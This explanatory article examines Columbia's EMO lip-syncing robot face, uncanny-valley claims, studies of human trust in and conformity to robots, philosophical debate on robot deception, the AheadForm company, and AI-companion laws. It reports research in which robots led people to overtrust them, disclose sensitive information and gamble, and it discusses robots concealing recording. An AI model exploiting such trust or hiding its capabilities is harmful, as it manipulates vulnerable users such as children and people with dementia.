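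The first has more direct support, because Tinwell and colleagues changed the timing of speech and asked how strange the speaker seemed. Support for the second comes from studies of silent expressions, gestures and conversational blunders. EMO's present lips therefore probably make it less eerie than a flapping jaw would, but the improvement may be modest. Martina Mara, who led the 2022 review and wasn't involved in the EMO study, called the lip motion "very impressive" in Science News Explores, but said that people usually respond to the consistency of the whole face. That agrees with the Tsinghua group's finding that lip synchronization alone doesn't explain realism.

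No experiment so far shows that lips matter more than eyes, skin or expression to how eerie a robot seems. There is even less evidence for Hu's statement that the team is close to crossing the uncanny valley, since nobody has measured where EMO stands in relation to it.

### "Creepy" and "terrifying"

Press reactions to EMO's videos were mixed, sometimes within a single article. Live Science called the face "creepy" in its headline, then wrote that the robot moves its mouth "exactly like a human" and so avoids the uncanny valley. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot Learned Expressions From YouTube, And The Results Are Terrifying* called the video "unnerving" but also said the method avoids the uncanny valley.

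Other coverage was more favorable. TechSpot's headline was *This humanoid robot learned realistic lip movements by watching YouTube*, while Reuters used a neutral one. The reporter for Science News Explores, who finds the androids Sophia and Ameca creepy, watched EMO sing and didn't find it creepy, though its head and eyes still seemed a bit jerky.

Headlines are poor evidence of how people feel about a robot, because editors choose them to attract readers and so favor words like "terrifying". Much of the coverage also drew on the university's announcement, which mentions the uncanny valley in its second paragraph, so writers had the idea in mind before they judged the face. Comments under a video are skewed too, because they come only from people who chose to watch and felt strongly enough to write.

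Individual reactions also vary a great deal. In the University of Cambridge's *Scientists identify possible source of the uncanny valley in the brain*, researcher Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten says there is "no one robot design that fits—or scares—all users". Even a viewer who sincerely finds EMO creepy might be reacting to its blue skin or jerky eyes, and nobody can tell from a single video how the same face would seem with worse lip movement.

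### How to test the claim on EMO

A proper test would vary EMO's lip movement while keeping the face and voice the same. One group could see EMO speak with a still mouth, another with the amplitude baseline's jaw movement, and a third with lip movement from EMO's own method. Three more groups would see the same three versions with natural blinking and eyebrow, eye and head movement added. Each person should see only one version, so that they can't work out from comparing versions that the study is about lips.

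Participants would rate eeriness and human likeness instead of choosing the most accurate performance. Mara and colleagues mention scales that Ho and MacDorman developed for uncanny valley research. If the team again recruited 1,300 people, each of the six groups would have about 216, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations between two groups. The 400-millisecond error lowered Barney's familiarity by about 0.35, so the study would probably detect an effect of that size.

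If better lip movement reduces eeriness by removing a mismatch, it should do so whether or not the upper face moves. If it also raises viewers' expectations, it should help less when the upper face is still, and might even make EMO eerier. Lipson's claim that "It's the lips" would be right only if moving the lips well reduced eeriness more than moving the upper face does.

Testing Hu's claim about crossing the uncanny valley requires a further comparison, with videos of a human speaker and a plainly mechanical robot saying the same words. The researchers could also mix the jaw-only commands with EMO's own in several different proportions. If EMO is climbing out of the valley, eeriness should first rise and then fall as the lips become more humanlike.

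Because the skin is removable, the team could compare blue and natural skin tones, provided they checked that the lips moved equally well under both. A smaller group should also meet the robot in person, because an edited video can hide motor noise and any delay before EMO answers.

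## Trust, attachment and deception by humanlike faces

Hu and colleagues suggest that people may trust a robot too little because its face looks lifeless, or too much because it looks alive. They argue that people may quickly lose interest or trust in a robot whose lips don't match its speech. They also warn that someone could exploit a robot's emotional appeal to win the trust of unsuspecting users, and that even a well-meant robot could create attachments "to the detriment of normal social relationships". They consider manipulation and excessive trust most dangerous for children, older adults and people with cognitive decline. They call on designers to guard against these risks but don't propose specific safeguards.

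EMO's developers also want robots to serve some of the same people. They name education, cognitive stimulation and elder care "for slowing cognitive decline" as uses, and Columbia Engineering's announcement adds entertainment and medicine. The two works the paper cites for these uses are both about education, so it offers no evidence that a talking face slows cognitive decline. The survey of EMO's lips doesn't provide that evidence either, because only two of its 1,300 raters were over 60.

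### Expressive robots in schools and care homes

One of the two cited works, *Expressive robots in education* by Saerbeck, Schut and colleagues (2010), gives some support to the idea that expressiveness helps. Children practised a language with iCat, a plastic robot cat that moves its eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and learned more efficiently when it behaved in a socially supportive way. But the supportive version also differed in how it gave feedback and guided the children's attention, so the improvement can't be attributed to the face alone.

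The other, *Social robots for education* by Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), is a review. It reports that robots have matched human tutors on some narrow tasks, and attributes much of the benefit to their physical presence. Nearly half of the studies used NAO, whose mouth doesn't move. A robot tutor evidently doesn't need realistic lip movements, though they might matter in a language lesson, where pupils copy the teacher's mouth. EMO would be a flawed model there, because it has no tongue to form "th" and takes its mouth shapes from a program trained on English.

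One of the largest trials of robots in elder care used PARO, a furry robot seal. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents, to one of three groups: sessions with PARO, sessions with PARO's robotic functions turned off, or usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the inactive one. In video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation with the working seal than residents receiving usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. PARO doesn't speak or have a human face, so any benefit it had didn't depend on either.

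Humanlike heads are also reaching care homes. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in September that a company in Dongguan was trialling its HUA-H robot in upmarket care centres (*西交大校友造仿生机器人，融了数千万元*, 2026). The robot starts conversations with cultural classics from residents' younger days, then asks questions that encourage them to talk about their lives and feelings. It also gives medication reminders and fall warnings. The article gives no results from the trial. Encouraging lonely people to talk may help them, but the robot also collects personal information from a group that Hu and colleagues single out as easy to exploit.

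### Trust, obedience and disclosure

Humanlike design tends to improve people's reactions to robots. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found a medium-sized positive effect overall. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. The meta-analysis found no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The studies covered many humanlike features besides faces, so the average doesn't predict how people would respond to better lip movement.

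People can also trust a robot too much when it has no humanlike face. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency in which a wheeled robot offered to lead people out of a building. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it guide someone badly.

*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) examines something closer to the manipulation that Hu and colleagues fear. Adults played a treasure hunt with iCub, a child-sized humanoid with a simple face. As they came to trust the robot, they disclosed sensitive information, followed its recommendations and gambled at its suggestion.

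The concern about children also has experimental support. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, asked people to match the lengths of lines while a group of small humanoid robots gave wrong answers aloud. Children aged seven to nine were right 87% of the time alone but only 75% of the time with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults conformed to other people but not to the robots. The robots were again NAOs, so moving lips weren't necessary for the effect.

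Evidence on how much people disclose to robots is mixed. In *Tell me more!* (2021), Laban, George and colleagues had participants talk to a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant, and they disclosed most to the person. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (2023), Laban, Kappas and colleagues had participants talk to the robot Pepper over video ten times in five weeks. Participants reported feeling less lonely, and they disclosed more as the weeks passed, so a first meeting may be a poor guide to what people will eventually tell a robot. Everyone talked to the same robot, so the study can't show how much its face contributed.

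None of these individual experiments compared good lip movement with bad. The 2026 study in which Pepper began to make mistakes varied the robot's expressiveness, but trust fell sharply whether or not Pepper was expressive.

A future experiment on EMO would also need to measure more than trust, because trust is harmful only when it is misplaced. Suppose someone working alone makes the right choice 80% of the time. Their accuracy would fall to 70% if they always followed a robot that was right 70% of the time, and rise to 90% if the robot was right 90% of the time. A face that makes people more obedient could therefore help or harm them, depending on the accuracy of the program that supplies the advice.

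Reports about text chatbots are more alarming, but they concern a different product. The legal commentator 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, cites a review of 71 news articles that described 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots, including suicides and psychiatric admissions. The articles show that people can become seriously attached to something without a face, but not how common such crises are or whether the chatbots caused them. In Columbia Engineering's announcement, Hu said that lip sync adds "a whole new depth" to the connection when the robot runs on ChatGPT or Gemini, but nobody has tested this with EMO.

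### Whether a smile without feeling deceives people

People can usually tell something about how a person feels from their smile, but a robot's smile shows only that its motors have moved. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes it deceptive.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot deceives people if it leads them to a false belief, even if nobody intended the deception. A lifelike face may lead people to overestimate a robot's abilities or to think it is sentient, and then to trust it with the care or companionship of vulnerable people. Dolls and cartoons would also be deceptive by this standard, which the Sharkeys can accept because they consider such deception wrong only when it harms individuals or society. Their case against any particular robot therefore depends on evidence of harm, and there is hardly any for lifelike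 lips.

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) take a stricter view in *In the hands of machines?*, objecting to robot companions for older people even when the robots make them happy, because the happiness depends on a mistake about what the robot is. Defenders can reply that audiences enjoy a puppet show without believing that the puppets are alive. That is a good answer for an adult who knows how the robot works, but a much weaker one for someone with dementia, who may not be able to remember this. Hu and colleagues propose these robots partly for people with cognitive decline.

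In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher (2020) argues that a robot isn't deceiving anyone when it displays affection without any inner feeling. People judge one another's feelings by outward behaviour, so he thinks consistent behaviour should be enough for robots as well. He agrees that a robot can deceive people about the outside world, for instance by telling a patient that a visitor has left when she hasn't. But he thinks critics should worry more about a robot that conceals something it can do, which he calls betrayal. If a robot like EMO closed its eyes, for example, someone might assume that the conversation was private while the microphone was still recording.

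Critics can answer that people judge each other on more than behaviour. They share the same kind of body and know from their own experience what people usually feel when they smile. Engineers know what produces each of EMO's movements, and it isn't a feeling. EMO also fails Danaher's test at present, since it has mouthed both a statement that it has no emotions and a song about wanting them. A company could fix the inconsistency with software that keeps a character's personality stable, which would bring EMO closer to passing without changing what it feels, if it feels anything. A critic could conclude that the test is too easy. Danaher could reply that nobody has a better one, even for judging other people.

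Some of the dispute may be easier to settle by considering each use of a robot separately. In *"Who's Johnny?"* (2015), which Hu and colleagues cite in their warning, Darling describes an experiment in which people hesitated longer before hitting a small toy robot with a mallet if it had a name and a story. She argues that designers should encourage people to see robots as lifelike where this helps, as in some therapy, and discourage it where attachment gets in the way, as when soldiers have to send a robot into danger. Changing a robot's name or story costs far less than building it a new face. On this view, the lab's decision to credit EMO with an album about "its experiences as a new robot" matters, as does how its lips move.

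But a plain description may not cancel the effect of a moving face. Lipson knows how his robots work, yet he said in January, "I can't help but smile back".

### AheadForm

Hu told the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *对话首形科技U航* (2026) that he founded AheadForm. The paper places AheadForm in New York. Business records quoted by 证券时报 in *三个月两轮数亿元融资，雷军追投的机器人公司只做一件事：造脸* list him as the legal representative of AheadForm's Shanghai company, which dates from June 2024. These accounts don't explain how the two companies are related.

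AheadForm was therefore about nine months old when *Science Robotics* received the lip study, in which Hu and his coauthors declared no competing interests. The paper lists AheadForm in Hu's address, but readers can't tell from this that he founded a business selling robot faces. His role gives him a commercial interest in claims about crossing the uncanny valley, though it is no reason to doubt the measurements.

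AheadForm's products fall into four series, according to 证券时报 and a copy of the company's home page, *We're Building A Head For AI*:

| Series | Example | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | F1 and M1 | Conversation at a desk or table |
| Elf | Xuan | Exhibition halls and shops |
| Mecha | Chappie | Characters from films |
| Mimetic | Tang Sanzang, a monk from Chinese literature | Made-to-order copies of a face and voice |

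The F1 has 26 degrees of freedom and EMO has 26 motors, but that isn't enough to show that the F1 uses EMO's hardware or lip-sync software. The home page mentions self-supervised AI and synchronized speech but doesn't name the Columbia method. 周 (2026), in *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮*, adds to the confusion by calling the girl-faced robot in one of the company's most popular videos "Emo".

The company has moved away from EMO's deliberately unnatural blue skin. According to 证券时报, the M1 has skin with human texture and elasticity, heated to 36.5°C. When a robot called Elf Xuan sang at a Shanghai conference in September, Xinhua's *Hyper-lifelike humanoid robot sings at Shanghai tech conference* (2026) introduced it with "Look twice. She's not a human singer."

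So far, the market looks more like entertainment than care. 周 lists game companies, tourist attractions, exhibitions and brand events as the likeliest buyers. In December 2025, AheadForm showed a life-sized robot of a character from a NetEase mobile game at a fan convention in Hangzhou. It raised two rounds of several hundred million yuan each within about three months in 2026, and plans a production line. But 周 notes that the company hasn't fully disclosed its prices, customers, orders or deliveries. Each custom character also takes a lot of engineering, and a screen is cheaper and easier to maintain.

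The home page also describes the Mimetic series as "a digital legacy and AI companion", which suggests copies of real people that could outlast them. Hu told 第一财经 that nobody can stop people from becoming fond of AI. He called a robot a new companion that makes up for something missing, and said he never meant it to replace friends or relatives. But a robot can replace them unintentionally if its owner spends evenings with it instead of going out.

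Hu also thinks long-term attachment depends on memory, and that people could form lasting bonds with an AI whose memory was continuous and unlimited, which today's technology can't provide. His company is working toward this with Character Mind, software that sits between a language model and the robot and gives the character a memory and a consistent personality. If he is right, this software may affect attachment more than the robot's lip movements do.

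Lipson said in January that "we have to go slowly and carefully". On 2 November 2026, Columbia Engineering released a university podcast episode with him, *Creative Machines and the Future of Robotics*. The university's summary covers creativity, the difficulty of AI in physical machines, and advice on why playing it safe can limit a person's impact, but does not mention EMO or the risks of emotional attachment.

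### What the law requires

China has the rules that most directly concern AI companionship. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies issued interim measures on humanlike AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. As 香港中通社 reports in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), the measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, education and work assistants are exempt unless they involve that kind of interaction.

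New rules on humanlike AI services require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and to remind them conspicuously if they show signs of dependence. The rules also ban encouraging emotional dependence that damages real relationships and manipulating people into unreasonable decisions, according to 郭 (2026) in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. They encourage companionship services for older people. Virtual relatives and partners are forbidden for minors, according to 张 and 蔡 (2026) in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*. A talking copy of a dead grandparent, sold as a companion for a child, would probably break that rule.

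The definition includes text, pictures, sound, video and other forms, and does not exclude robots. The legal newspaper 法治日报 interviewed legal experts about companion robots for *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). One of them, Zhang Li, treated the measures as covering these robots but said more detailed standards and liability rules are still needed. He recommended clear signals when cameras and microphones are on, an easy way to turn them off, and no advertising that promises to replace family or cure loneliness.

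Providers must submit a safety assessment if they have a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month, among other triggers. A successful robot maker could stay well below both numbers. The Chinese company UBTech, for example, reported 13,000 orders for its lifelike U1 robots in the summer of 2026.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article doesn't exclude robots, so a warm, realistic robot face might need a notice, though a blue silicone head on a table may not.

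Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that exploits weaknesses due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot tutor could therefore move its lips but couldn't use its eye cameras to judge whether pupils were bored or upset.

In the United States, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both cover systems that can sustain a humanlike relationship over time, and neither is limited to systems on screens. Both require companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could be misled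 into thinking they were talking to a human, and reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. California exempts simple voice assistants in speakers, unless they sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke an emotional response.

The same face could thus fall under different rules depending on its job. This table follows the wording of the laws, since none of them mentions a robot like EMO:

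| Use | China's measures | EU notice duty | New York and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miming to a recorded song on stage | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Answering visitors' questions at a front desk | Usually not covered | Covered, unless it is obviously a robot | Usually not covered |
| Talking daily with one person and remembering it | Covered | Covered, unless it is obviously a robot | Probably covered |

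A robot can also change category without any change to its hardware. 张 warns that people turn to general-purpose chatbots for comfort, however companies categorize the chatbots. Similarly, a front-desk robot with a good memory could become a companion to someone who stops to talk to it every morning.
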